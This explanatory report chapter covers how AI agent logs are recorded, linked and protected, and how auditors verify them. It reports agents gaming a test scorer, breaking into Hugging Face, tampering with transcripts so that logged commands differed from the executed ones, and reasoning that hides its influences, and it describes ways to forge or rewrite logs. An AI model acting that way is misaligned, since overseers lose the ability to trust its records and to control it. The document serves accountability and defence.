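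Together, these records can establish what changed, when, and under which account. For changes that go through the controller, the routers record only the controller's account, so the operator needs the controller's log to trace those changes to the agent. An auditor has only the agent log to show what the model requested and what the harness did with that request before anything reached the operator.

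### Testing whether outsiders can check an agent log

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone absent from an agent's run can check the record its harness wrote. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct doesn't prove what it did.

The researchers began by searching the source code of sixteen published agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. None had one. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict, and a model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. People did not recheck this property. On the other properties, two annotators agreed with the model in 26 of 33 cases, slightly below the researchers' 80% threshold,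 so the researchers base no claims on those. The sample includes only frameworks with public source code, and a vendor's private harness might do better.

The experiments used five coding harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. The fourteen tasks were eight small programs that reproduce failures from production incidents and six real bugs from a public benchmark. Each run lasted at most seven minutes. A Claude model and a DeepSeek model each drove 140 runs, and GPT-5.5 drove 84 on three of the harnesses.

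#### Sealed but false records

People often suggest protecting agent logs with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits can be detected. Dai and colleagues added one to aider's record and then made aider falsify the record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had edited the entries after aider wrote them. Similarly, if the vendor's harness writes "40 gigabits spare" when the controller reported 10, the hash chain will still verify.

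SWE-agent's records were incomplete even without interference. It accepts one tool call per reply, so when a model sends several, it rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. It records neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records lacked tool calls on 19 of the 28 runs with GPT-5.5, either for this reason or because the harness rejected an argument. Suppose the fault-repair agent's harness did the same, and the model sent two calls in one reply, one to move traffic to link B and one to alert the engineer on call. If the model then repeated only the route change, the log would omit its attempt to alert the engineer, making the agent look more reckless than it was.

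Such gaps were uncommon overall. Dai and colleagues compared 365 untouched records with an outside account and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. But a reader cannot tell from a record alone whether it is misleading.

#### What readers noticed

Dai and colleagues tested whether careful readers could still spot something odd. They changed one place in each of 115 records by removing, altering or adding text. They used only changes so subtle that a strong model, given the original and the altered copy side by side, did no better than chance at choosing the altered one. Language models and people then read the records one at a time.

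| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Clean records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% mostly reflects a tendency to reject records, since it also rejected two clean records in five. Even Claude's 5% false-positive rate would produce mostly false flags if only one record in a hundred were altered. Of 10,000 records, Claude would correctly flag 49 and wrongly flag 495, so about ten of every eleven flags would be false. An auditor who expects clumsier forgeries can hope for better results.

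Missing replies were even harder to detect. When the researchers asked whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones. The models caught inserted sentences more often, with Claude flagging all 14 and DeepSeek 11, but only because the question prompted them to look for errors. When asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the false sentence every time as the agent's own report.

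Given the record, these same models named the fault in 74% to 91% of the main set of runs, compared with at most 17% when given only the finished code. However, each model overstated how much of its evidence had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An operator that has a language model summarise the vendor's log may therefore get a correct diagnosis stated with too much confidence.

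#### Adding a second writer

Dai and colleagues then kept another record, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. Every request to the model had to pass through a logging program, and a monitor recorded the processes started and the files changed. A simple program compared the ledger with the harness's record to find entries missing from either one.

| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
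|---|---|---|
| New records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 under the exceptions fixed in advance |
| GPT-5.5 runs, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Later runs of cline and opencode, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Most of the 37 false alarms in the first row came from the last tool result of a run, which is harmless because it never goes back to the model. The researchers added exceptions after reading those records, so the single remaining false alarm is weak evidence of how the check would do on new records. The other two rows don't have this problem. With no false alarm in 140 clean records, the true rate could still be about 2%, by the same calculation as for Aegis. At that rate, a vendor's agent with 50 runs a day would cause only about one false alarm a day. The comparison also reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 clean records, but those entries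 really were missing from SWE-agent's records.

The researchers also gave a language model the checking rules and had it forge entries. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, while all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded, because the checks tested only whether the ledger contained the sentence. A one-line fix that counts each genuine entry only once stopped this kind of forgery, but the fixed version wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from cline.

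A harness can also give the model the same false information that it puts in the record. In 14 runs, a program changed any failed test result to a pass before the model received it, so the false results also entered the ledger of model traffic. The monitor on the computer separately recorded how each test process ended, which exposed the false results in all 11 runs where a test failed.

#### From coding agents to networks

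All of this evidence comes from coding agents on short tasks, with one organisation running every component. Nobody has measured how often the same comparison would catch an alteration in a network agent's log. The hash-chain result should also hold for network agents, because it doesn't depend on the task, but the detection rates may not. A test process ends with a clear pass or fail, whereas a router's "OK" means only that it accepted the setting, and the effect on customers appears later, in other measurements.

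In the invented case, an operator would also have only half of this ledger, because it can't record what passes between the vendor's harness and the cloud company's model. Records from its gateway and controller can reveal a route change that the agent log omits, or a refusal that the log reports but that never happened. If the harness drops the model's request to alert an engineer, the operator has no record to check the log against, though the cloud company might. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched their ledger exactly.

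### Two companies' records of one intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had not given the agents any task, but this is a rare case in which both the company running the agents and the company they acted on published what their records contained.

The attack took place mainly from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. Its monitoring had flagged the intrusion, and the company had used a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attacker touched and separate real damage from decoys. It concluded that an automated agent system was responsible, but it didn't know which model powered the agents.

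According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's own systems, but nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They reported the credentials to Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account, but only the two companies' records together linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents.

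So the victim, Hugging Face, recognised the attack at least three days before OpenAI's alert. OpenAI's first public account, published on 21 July, makes this hard to see. OpenAI (2026) described the break-in and then stated that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". According to OpenAI's later report, the team had discovered trouble inside OpenAI and needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm the rest.

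OpenAI had earlier warnings. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May that agents under test had reached the internet. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI revoked credentials and deleted the messages the agents had left there for each other. Deleting the messages was a reasonable way to stop other agents from using them, but it also shows how a company can destroy evidence during a clean-up without meaning to hide anything, unless someone copies it first. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

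### What only the agent log contains

Hugging Face's log could not show what the agents were trying to achieve. OpenAI first said that they were after the solutions to a test of hacking skill. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after analysing about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. It found that the agents seemed mainly interested in learning how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. This matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the solutions better would not have removed the motive.

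The fault-repair agent's log could be just as useful. It may contain a sentence in a trouble ticket that the model treated as an instruction, an abandoned plan to use link C, or a tool call that the harness refused before it left the vendor's servers. The operator's own records have none of these. They can show that the agent requested link B five nights in a row, but an engineer who wants to stop the requests needs to know what input the model was given.

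However, even if the harness records a reason faithfully, the log proves only that the model wrote it, not that it influenced what the model did. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influences their answers by adding hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but a fluent explanation isn't evidence that they do.

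An engineer can treat the stated reason as a guess to test. If the agent logs that it chose link B because the link had 40 gigabits to spare, the vendor can rerun the same alarm with 5 gigabits in that field. If the agent still chooses link B most of the time, spare capacity wasn't the reason. METR's conclusion about motives is similarly stronger than a single log entry because many agents wrote about the scoring program and also spent much of their effort experimenting with it. Their reasoning may also have been unusually frank, since they seemed to assume that the scorer would not read it. Training a model to write reassuring explanations would make its explanations less useful.

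The agents also tampered with the transcripts. Some altered the software that ran their tool calls, so that the transcript contained one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases it noticed were small tests, and the preparations for them remained visible in the transcripts. But it couldn't rule out that it had missed more elaborate ones. An honest vendor can therefore deliver a false log if its agent has access to the code that runs the tools. This is another reason to compare the agent log with what the controller received.

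The transcripts and the victim's account agree on at least one important point. Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, and METR found that the agents' access ended then.

### The operator's own conflict of interest

The controller's log is an independent record in a dispute about the vendor's agent, but not when a regulator asks whether the operator set the limit on link B too high, because the operator keeps the log. An administrator could change the old limit in the stored history, or delete the approval that a tired engineer gave at 2:12, and blame the agent.

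The vendor's log would then be the more independent one. The vendor's harness received the refusals and the grant, so it may hold a copy of the approval that the operator no longer has. In the Optus outage, according to RNZ, the operator had given the vendor incorrect instructions. A vendor in that position needs its own copy of what it received, or it has to rely on its customer to have kept an accurate one.

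The operator and the vendor can, with little effort, regularly exchange checkpoints, which are copies of their logs' latest fingerprints, so that neither can rewrite its log unnoticed. This works as long as they distrust each other. After an outage that cut off emergency calls, however, both might prefer to describe it as a hardware fault. To guard against this, a regulator or customer needs the checkpoints to be held by a party that neither the operator nor the vendor controls, such as an archive service, an auditor or the regulator itself.

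An outside holder has to receive its copies soon after the events, ideally within minutes, before anyone knows which entries will be embarrassing. The holder can then prove that its copy of the log from 2:15 differs from the one the operator produced in court. Keeping a copy doesn't make a false entry accurate, though, and the holder won't notice if an entry was never sent.

The model provider is a more informative outsider because it takes part in the run and keeps its own copies of the model's requests and replies. But in the invented case, the vendor rents the model from the provider, so the operator would need the vendor's cooperation to get those copies. The provider may also delete them after a few weeks, and it isn't neutral if the dispute is about whether its model misbehaved.

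An outside investigator brought in after an incident is no substitute for an outside party that holds the records from the start. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions for METR's investigation, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it said that any removal important to its conclusions was noted in the report. It also received a much fuller set of transcripts after pointing out gaps in an earlier one. METR has called for investigators to have complete transcripts, the ability to run the models involved and interviews with staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even with that access, an investigator who first receives the records weeks later depends on the company to have kept all of them, whereas an outside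 party with copies from the first day could count any that were missing.

An outside holder matters most for an operator that builds and runs its own agent, as Deutsche Telekom does with MINDR, because no separate agent vendor keeps a log that could be used to dispute the operator's. It is also worth having for any change that could cut off emergency calls or require the operator to report to a regulator. Under a managed service, the operator should at least have its routers send their records straight to its own server. For a restart that disconnected a few phones for ten seconds, the operator's ordinary logs are enough.

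## What to record, and how to link and protect the records

A week after the outage, the auditor asks for all records of the move to link B. The operator produces a gateway entry, a grant and notifications from twelve routers, and the vendor produces a transcript. Someone then has to work out which entries concern the same change and whether anyone has edited them since. Both jobs are much easier if the two companies agree before the agent starts on which fields to record, what identifier to share and how they will protect the logs.

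### The fields of a useful record

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by seven items: the chain of people and programs whose authority it uses, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of the permission, the time and session, and the evidence of what prompted it. These items cover the request, but an auditor also needs to know the results of the checks and what happened next.

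If a faulty harness turns "link C" into "link B", a record with a single "action" field doesn't show the change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore uses separate fields for the action the model proposed, each check's verdict and policy version, the human approval, the command that ran, and its effects.

In this version of the invented case, the operator has a gateway and an approval step but hasn't built the capacity check yet. The gateway's record of the route change could look like this.

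| Field | Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Record 88214; incident 4471; caused by record 88209, the alarm | Which events belong together |
| Writer | The operator's gateway, version 5.3 | Whose account this is |
| Agent | Fault-repair agent, version 3.2; model version as the vendor declared it | Whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Acting for | The operator's network operations desk | Whose authority the agent used |
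| Grant | Number 1907, for this change only; approved by engineer 17 at 2:12:05; expires 2:17:05 | Who permitted it, and until when |
| Policy | Route rules, version 41 | Which rules applied that night |
| Action and arguments | Change route; region north; from link A to link B | What the agent requested |
| Facts checked | Incident 4471 open; spare capacity on link B not checked | What the decision relied on |
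| Decision | Allowed at 2:12:20 | Whether the check worked as written |
| Command | Controller job 5521, twelve routers | Where to look in the controller's log |
| Result | Applied at 2:12:31; link B overloaded at 2:13:10; not confirmed; old settings back at 2:22:31 | What happened to the network |

The policy version is easy to forget, but an auditor needs it to see why the gateway allowed the agent's change if an engineer has since tightened the rules. The record also marks the model version as the vendor's claim because the gateway can't verify it.

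Timestamps from different companies may put events in the wrong order because their clocks can disagree. If the vendor's clock runs twenty seconds fast, the agent log will show the request arriving after the gateway allowed it. The "caused by" reference preserves the correct order.

Structured fields also speed up investigations. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a simulated log for the check on a particular destructive command. A plain text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search on the structured fields returned only the correct entry. Plain text search is a weak baseline, so the gain over a good existing logging system is probably smaller.

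### Refused and failed attempts

If the agent had asked for link C at 2:11 and the gateway had refused because engineers were working on that link, the record would have the same fields, with no command and with a reason for the decision.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft from the company CyberSecAI, proposes a standard log format for agents. It includes nine machine-readable codes for refusal reasons, such as a revoked agent or a missing permission. None of them covers maintenance on link C, but an operator may add its own codes. Engineers can use the codes to count refusals by reason. If an agent is refused three hundred times in a week for the same reason, then a rule is probably badly written or the agent has misunderstood its task.

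If the controller's reply never arrives, the gateway should record the result as unknown rather than failed, because the change may have gone through. Sharif's format uses "success" both for an action that a check has allowed and for one that has finished, so a count of successes could include changes that never took effect. Recording the decision and the result in separate fields avoids this.

The log should also record that no confirmation came before 2:22. The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), counts an expected change that doesn't occur as an event.

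### Joining the records of different companies

For the records that each party keeps of its own behaviour, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types.

| Record | What it captures | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, instructions, approvals and refusals | The engineer's phone shows "north, link A to link B", and the engineer approves |
| Authorization transition | Permissions before and after a change, what triggered it and who was responsible | Before: read and restart. After: also this one route change, until 2:17 |
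| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what, and with which limits | The repair agent lets a second agent read link B's counters for ten minutes |
| Action | An event at the point where it took effect | The controller applies the change to the routers |

The authorization transitions are the most unusual part. Ordinary logs contain single approvals, so an auditor has to infer what else the agent was allowed to do at the time. The auditor can instead replay the transitions in order up to 2:12 and list every permission the agent had at that moment.

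All four types carry a trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole repair, and a parent identifier, which points to the event that caused the current one. The programs pass both identifiers with each request, either in the headers of a web request or inside the access token. An auditor can then collect everything with the same trace identifier and follow the parent identifiers back from the route change to the alarm, without needing a central system to match the records.

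This works only where programs copy the identifier. When the controller contacts a router under its own account, the router records the controller's session but not incident 4471. The controller should therefore write the session number and the trace identifier in the same entry. The gateway should also issue the identifier itself, or at least check it against open incidents, because a vendor's harness could attach the wrong one by mistake or on purpose.

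The architecture starts from a user's request, but the repair started from an alarm while the engineer was asleep. The operator can supply the missing first link by recording its standing instruction to the agent, such as "repair faults in the north within these limits". Kühlewind and Birkholz allow for a record format for interactions with network devices to be added later.

Passing identifiers between companies also reveals information. A vendor that receives the full chain of delegation can learn which other vendors' agents the operator uses and roughly how large the job was. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier at the company's boundary and keeping the mapping between them inside the company. An auditor then needs the operator's cooperation to follow the chain across that boundary, which is acceptable for most repairs.

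#### What the architecture does not solve

Kühlewind and Birkholz name three cases their architecture doesn't solve. A service may refuse to record what happened at its own boundary. All the parties may collude. And the model behind the agent may have bad aims, in which case the records will accurately document a harmful decision. They also limit the architecture to establishing afterwards what happened, so it would not have stopped the route change.

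Of the three, the refusal to record is the most likely to trouble an operator. It needn't involve bad faith, since an old controller that logs commands without their arguments has the same effect. Before relying on the chain, the operator should run a test change through every component and look for any step where the trail ends.

The proposal still has little support, and its field names are placeholders. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for an IETF session on the subject, but the request was declined in July 2026. The draft's latest version appeared two months later, so work on it continues.

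### What OpenTelemetry adds

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open-source standard for the measurements that programs report about themselves. These include traces. A trace records a request's path through several programs as a series of timed steps called spans. Each span has a name, a start time, an end time, and the identity of the span that caused it. A trace of the repair might show three seconds in the model, 40 milliseconds in the gateway and eleven seconds in the controller. An engineer who wants to know why a repair was slow will learn more from a trace than from an audit record.

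An operator can link records by reusing the common identifier that traces already carry in request headers. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider the W3C's standard for these headers a possible basis, but it would need extra fields for identity, delegation and permissions. A trace can show that the gateway called the controller at 2:12 without showing that engineer 17 had approved the call.

Bindschaedler and colleagues object that tracing tools assume a cooperative operator, who produces the data, reads it and can change it. Many operators also save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. If an operator keeps one trace in a hundred at random, there is a 99% chance that the trace of the bad route change is missing. Engineers should keep using traces for performance, and record every action in a separate audit log with the same trace identifier.

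### Protecting the log from later changes

#### Append-only storage

The operator can send each entry to storage that accepts new entries but rejects changes and deletions, so an engineer with an ordinary account can't remove an embarrassing approval. But whoever administers the storage may be able to replace the whole log, and a reader of the new log would not notice. Sharif suggests that a different party run the append-only copy while the operator keeps a searchable one, and that someone compare the two every hour or day.

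#### Hash chain

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and finding a different text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each record *r* includes a field *p* with the fingerprint of the record before it:

$$p_1 = \text{none}, \qquad p_n = H(r_{n-1})$$

Here are three entries with invented fingerprints, shortened to four characters:

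| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of the entry before | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:10, restart session manager 4, allowed | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 2:11, north to link C, refused | 7c1e | 93ab |
| 3 | 2:12, north to link B, allowed | 93ab | e05d |

If someone changes "refused" to "allowed" in entry 2, its fingerprint might become 41f0, which doesn't match the 93ab stored in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the match. But entry 3 is unprotected because no later entry contains its fingerprint, e05d.

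Bindschaedler and colleagues found this gap in a simulated log of 10,000 entries. They edited entries at ten positions and deleted entries at the same ten. The chain exposed every edit and deletion except those at the last entry.

Those alterations evidently left the later fingerprints untouched. Someone who controls the log can edit entry 2 and recompute every fingerprint after it, and the rebuilt chain will still verify. The prototype takes about 48 microseconds to record an entry, so rebuilding a log of 10,000 entries would take roughly half a second. A hash chain alone therefore exposes careless edits and edits by someone who can reach only part of the log, but not a rewrite by the log's owner or an entry that was false when the harness wrote it.

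Sharif's format is also weak because each session starts a new chain, with an empty field for the previous fingerprint. If a vendor's harness opens a session for every alarm, someone can delete the entire 2:10 session without breaking any chain. Sharif recommends storing a final fingerprint of each session elsewhere, but doesn't require it. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid the problem by linking each batch of entries to the batch before it.

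#### Signature

The program that writes an entry can sign it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Verification exposes entries that someone without the private key has added or altered, and it makes it hard for the key's owner to deny having signed an entry. It doesn't expose missing entries or false entries signed by the key's owner.

Who holds the signing key therefore matters more than the type of signature. If the vendor's harness signs the entries, an attacker who takes over the harness can sign false ones. Sharif recommends that an independent recorder, such as a gateway, sign with its own key. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), another Internet-Draft, has the log's operator sign the entries, so the agent can't forge its own records.

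#### Checkpoint

A checkpoint exposes the rewrite that a hash chain misses, because its outside holder still has the fingerprint e05d for entry 3.

A fingerprint protects log entries only once a copy of it has been sent outside the operator's systems. Bindschaedler and colleagues send one fingerprint for every 100 entries. An operator whose agents take 30,000 actions a day would fill a batch of 100 in just under five minutes on average, and take longer on a quiet night. Until the batch is complete, an administrator could rewrite anything in it without contradicting a fingerprint already sent. It is safer to send a fingerprint every minute, however many entries there are.

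#### Public transparency log

The party holding the checkpoints might also cheat, for example by confirming one version of the log to the operator and another to the regulator. A transparency log helps expose this because its readers can check that they all see the same history. It is a public append-only list that issues a signed receipt for each submission. The operator needs to publish only fingerprints of its records.

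The log's program combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single one remains for the whole batch. To prove that one record belongs to a day's 30,000, the operator needs only the record and the neighbouring fingerprint at each level:

$$\lceil \log_2 30{,}000 \rceil = 15 \text{ fingerprints}, \quad 15 \times 32 \text{ bytes} = 480 \text{ bytes}$$

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the use of two versions of a log by splitting a log at ten positions. Checking a single log detected none of the splits because each version was internally consistent, but comparison with the published fingerprints detected all ten.

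Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their fingerprints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company runs. At the prices they use, recording 30,000 actions a day for six months would cost about $126 on a cheap secondary network and about $378,000 on the main Ethereum network. They claim that with a blockchain, the parties to a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. But an operator and its agent vendor sign a contract before the first command, so they can name a log or an archive in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that this may be cheaper and simpler, though they didn't test the alternatives.

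The company running a public log could still fail or cheat, so Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering important records with several logs and comparing them. They also warn that a registration reveals that something happened and when, even if it contains only a fingerprint. A competitor could notice a burst of registrations at 2:12. Registering one fingerprint every minute, whether or not there was any activity, would hide the burst.

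#### Attestation

The measures described so far protect log entries after the harness has written them. An attestation covers the harness itself. If a vendor installed a version that doesn't log refusals, the attestation would no longer match the version the operator approved.

In Bodea and colleagues' Omega, each log entry ties an output to the agent's identity, its input, its context and the policy applied. Measuring all the software for every action would be slow, so Omega measures the fixed parts once and after that measures only the parts that change.

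An attestation doesn't show that the approved software works well. SWE-agent, the coding harness that silently dropped some of the model's tool calls in the *Hearsay* tests, would pass because the omission is part of its published code. An attestation also doesn't catch a number that was already wrong when the software received it, such as 40 gigabits of spare capacity on link B.

None of these protections reveals an action that was never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system. As future work, they suggest attesting the gateway so that an outsider could check that the operator hadn't altered it to skip the recorder. Even then, actions that reached the controller by another route would not appear in the gateway's log.

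### Writing the record before or after the action

No command can pass the gateway unrecorded if the gateway writes the record and waits for storage to confirm it before sending the command. If the gateway sends the command first, a crash between the two steps leaves a changed network and no record.

A crash in this second arrangement can leave a record of a command that never went out, so the gateway needs to add another entry with the result. If an entry from 2:12 has no result by 2:20, someone has to check the controller to find out what happened.

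The larger cost is that a broken log now stops the agent. A log that works 99.9% of the time would keep the agent from acting for about nine hours a year, and a full disk during an outage would block repairs when customers need them. Two separate stores, of which either one is enough, reduce this to about half a minute a year if they fail independently:

$$0.001^2 \times 8760 \text{ hours} \approx 0.009 \text{ hours} \approx 32 \text{ seconds}$$

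They won't be fully independent if they share a network that the fault has cut, so the operator should put one next to the gateway.

Sharif requires the program to log before acting only in some cases. Every record must state whether it was written before, during or after the action. The program must log beforehand any decision to refuse an action, pass it to a person or refuse a delegation. If the check allows an action, the program can write the record at any point, unless the agent counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. For a high-risk agent, the program must record the authorisation before every action that moves money, hands work to another agent or changes anything outside the agent, which would include the route change.

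Even for those agents, the draft doesn't require the record to be in permanent storage before the action starts, so a record in the gateway's memory might qualify and then be lost in a crash. If a record is missing, the agent adds a note about the gap when it resumes.

The label is also only a claim by whoever wrote the record. In Sharif's sample log, one entry labels a call to a screening service as recorded beforehand, yet includes the call's duration of 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the call finished. To prove that the record came before the action, the operator needs a timestamp from an outside source, obtained before the action. Sharif estimates that each timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, which is acceptable for a route change but wasteful for reading a counter.

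The operator can require restarts and route changes to be recorded before they run, and record reads afterwards. Most of an agent's calls are probably reads, so if the log failed, the agent could still diagnose faults but not act on them. The gateway should let through commands that undo a change even when the log is down, and keep a temporary record of them. Dembowski is working on the same problem in another Internet-Draft, which aims to let outsiders verify that a policy check came before the action.

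### How much storage the records need

Fifteen agents as busy as the fault-repair agent would take 30,000 actions a day. Sharif estimates 800 to 2,000 bytes for a record with optional fields. At 2 KB each, and at 200 KB with the complete prompts, six months of records come to

$$30{,}000 \times 2 \text{ KB} \times 183 \approx 11 \text{ GB}$$

$$30{,}000 \times 200 \text{ KB} \times 183 \approx 1.1 \text{ TB}$$

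The smaller log fits on a phone and the larger one on a single ordinary disk. Writing one entry before each action and one after would at most double the size of the smaller log, and compression would shrink both logs. The law may require some operators to keep records for longer, but storage cost is rarely a good reason to leave out a field.

Full prompts also repeat a lot of text, since the harness usually resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. If a repair has forty steps and each adds 5 KB, the forty prompts total 4.1 MB but contain only 200 KB of distinct text. A vendor can store each new piece once, along with a fingerprint of every complete prompt. An auditor can then rebuild any prompt and check it against its fingerprint.

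### Secrets and personal data

Full prompts need care mainly because they can include sensitive data the agent has read, such as keys in a router configuration or a customer's name and phone number in a trouble ticket. If the harness logs its complete requests, it may also store the credential for the gateway, and anyone who can read the log can then act as the agent. The programs that write logs should replace credentials with the grant's number before anything reaches storage.

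For personal data, Sharif goes much further and bans raw inputs and outputs from the log. The record contains only fingerprints of them, even for the arguments of a tool call. The raw content can go in a separate store with tighter access.

This is too strict for a network operator. Arguments such as "North, link A to link B" aren't personal data, and they are the first thing an auditor wants to know. Also, if the vendor gives the operator a fingerprint of a prompt and later deletes the prompt, the operator can prove that some prompt existed but not what it contained. The operator should keep the arguments readable in its own log and use fingerprints for tickets and prompts.

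Anyone who has a fingerprint can recover the original data if it is short enough to guess, although Sharif claims that nobody can. For example, a good graphics card can compute the fingerprints of all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers within seconds and look for a match. Adding a long random value to each item before computing its fingerprint, and keeping that value with the content, prevents such guessing.

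When the law requires deleting a record from a log that is supposed to be permanent, Sharif replaces the record with a placeholder containing its fingerprint, so the next entry still has a fingerprint to match. But the placeholder gives only a stated reason for the deletion, so an auditor can't tell whether the record held a customer's address or an engineer's mistake.

Bindschaedler and colleagues have a cleaner solution. Their permanent log stores only a fingerprint of the sensitive content and a few details such as the tool's name and the time, so the operator can delete the content without altering the chain. They also encrypt the content of each entry with its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the rest.

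However, these keys derive from a common key for each batch. A court that obtains the common key can read the whole batch, and an operator that wants to erase one entry by destroying keys has to destroy or replace the common key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies data-protection law.

### Standards in preparation

An operator that wants a finished standard for all this will have to wait. The most advanced candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, which sets common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage, the last before publication. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German institute's page for its own edition, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026",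 which suggests publication in 2026 but doesn't prove it. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives June 2027 as the publication date of the European edition.

CEN's own draft, prEN 18229-1, is further behind. It went out to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it in May 2027. Its contents list includes a long section on remote biometric identification but none on agents, tool calls or delegation, so even the finished text may leave the operator to choose most of the fields in the record above.

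Sharif's draft claims to fit both ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, but it describes the first as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems and the second as one on transparency. Both standards are about logging, so an operator shouldn't rely on the draft's compliance tables.

In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could identify and authorise AI agents. NIST also asked for comments on tamper-resistant logging of the agents' actions. It uses concept papers to gather opinions for possible projects, and they don't set requirements.

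Competing Internet-Drafts keep appearing. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for an agent's conversations, and Kühlewind and Birkholz favour it for the dialogue between a user and an agent. None of these drafts is a safe basis for a five-year contract. The operator can instead list the required fields in the contract by name and meaning, and require the vendor to export them in a documented format. The operator can convert the records fairly easily later, but can't recover a field that the harness never wrote.

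## Checking the records after the fact

After the outage, the operator assures its regulator that "an engineer approves every change" the agent makes. Even with good logs, an auditor can't test that claim, because it's unclear whether a restart is a change, whether one approval may cover several changes, and whether a click in the vendor's window counts as approval. If the parties settle these questions after someone has read the records, each will argue for the interpretation that suits it.

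### Turning a statement into an auditable claim

Before professional auditors accept a job, they ask whether they have suitable criteria and can obtain the evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this practice to statements about agents. A claim is auditable if the auditor can obtain the records and someone has specified four things before the check: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable on its own because it leaves all four unspecified.

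For the fault-repair agent, the operator could fill in the form like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | "An engineer approves every change." |
| Policy and version | Route rules, version 41: each change must fall within a grant for that region and those links, which a signed-in engineer approved before the change ran |
| Actions and period | Changes by the agent to router settings, 1 to 30 September |
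| Records and writers | Agent log (vendor's harness); grant log (operator's authorization server); device records (operator's routers) |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts below |
| Out of reach | Whether the engineer understood the change |

The rewritten claim excludes restarts, so it is narrower than the one the regulator heard. The operator should give the regulator the narrower version too, or the audit will appear to confirm more than it tested.

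A screenshot of a settings page with approvals switched on can't replace these records, because it shows how someone configured the agent, not what happened. The agent's own summary of its work can't replace them either. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 coding sessions and found that a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions on average. Much of the gap is ordinary brevity, since the median session had 59 actions and its report made four statements, but an auditor who read only the summaries would still miss most of the actions.

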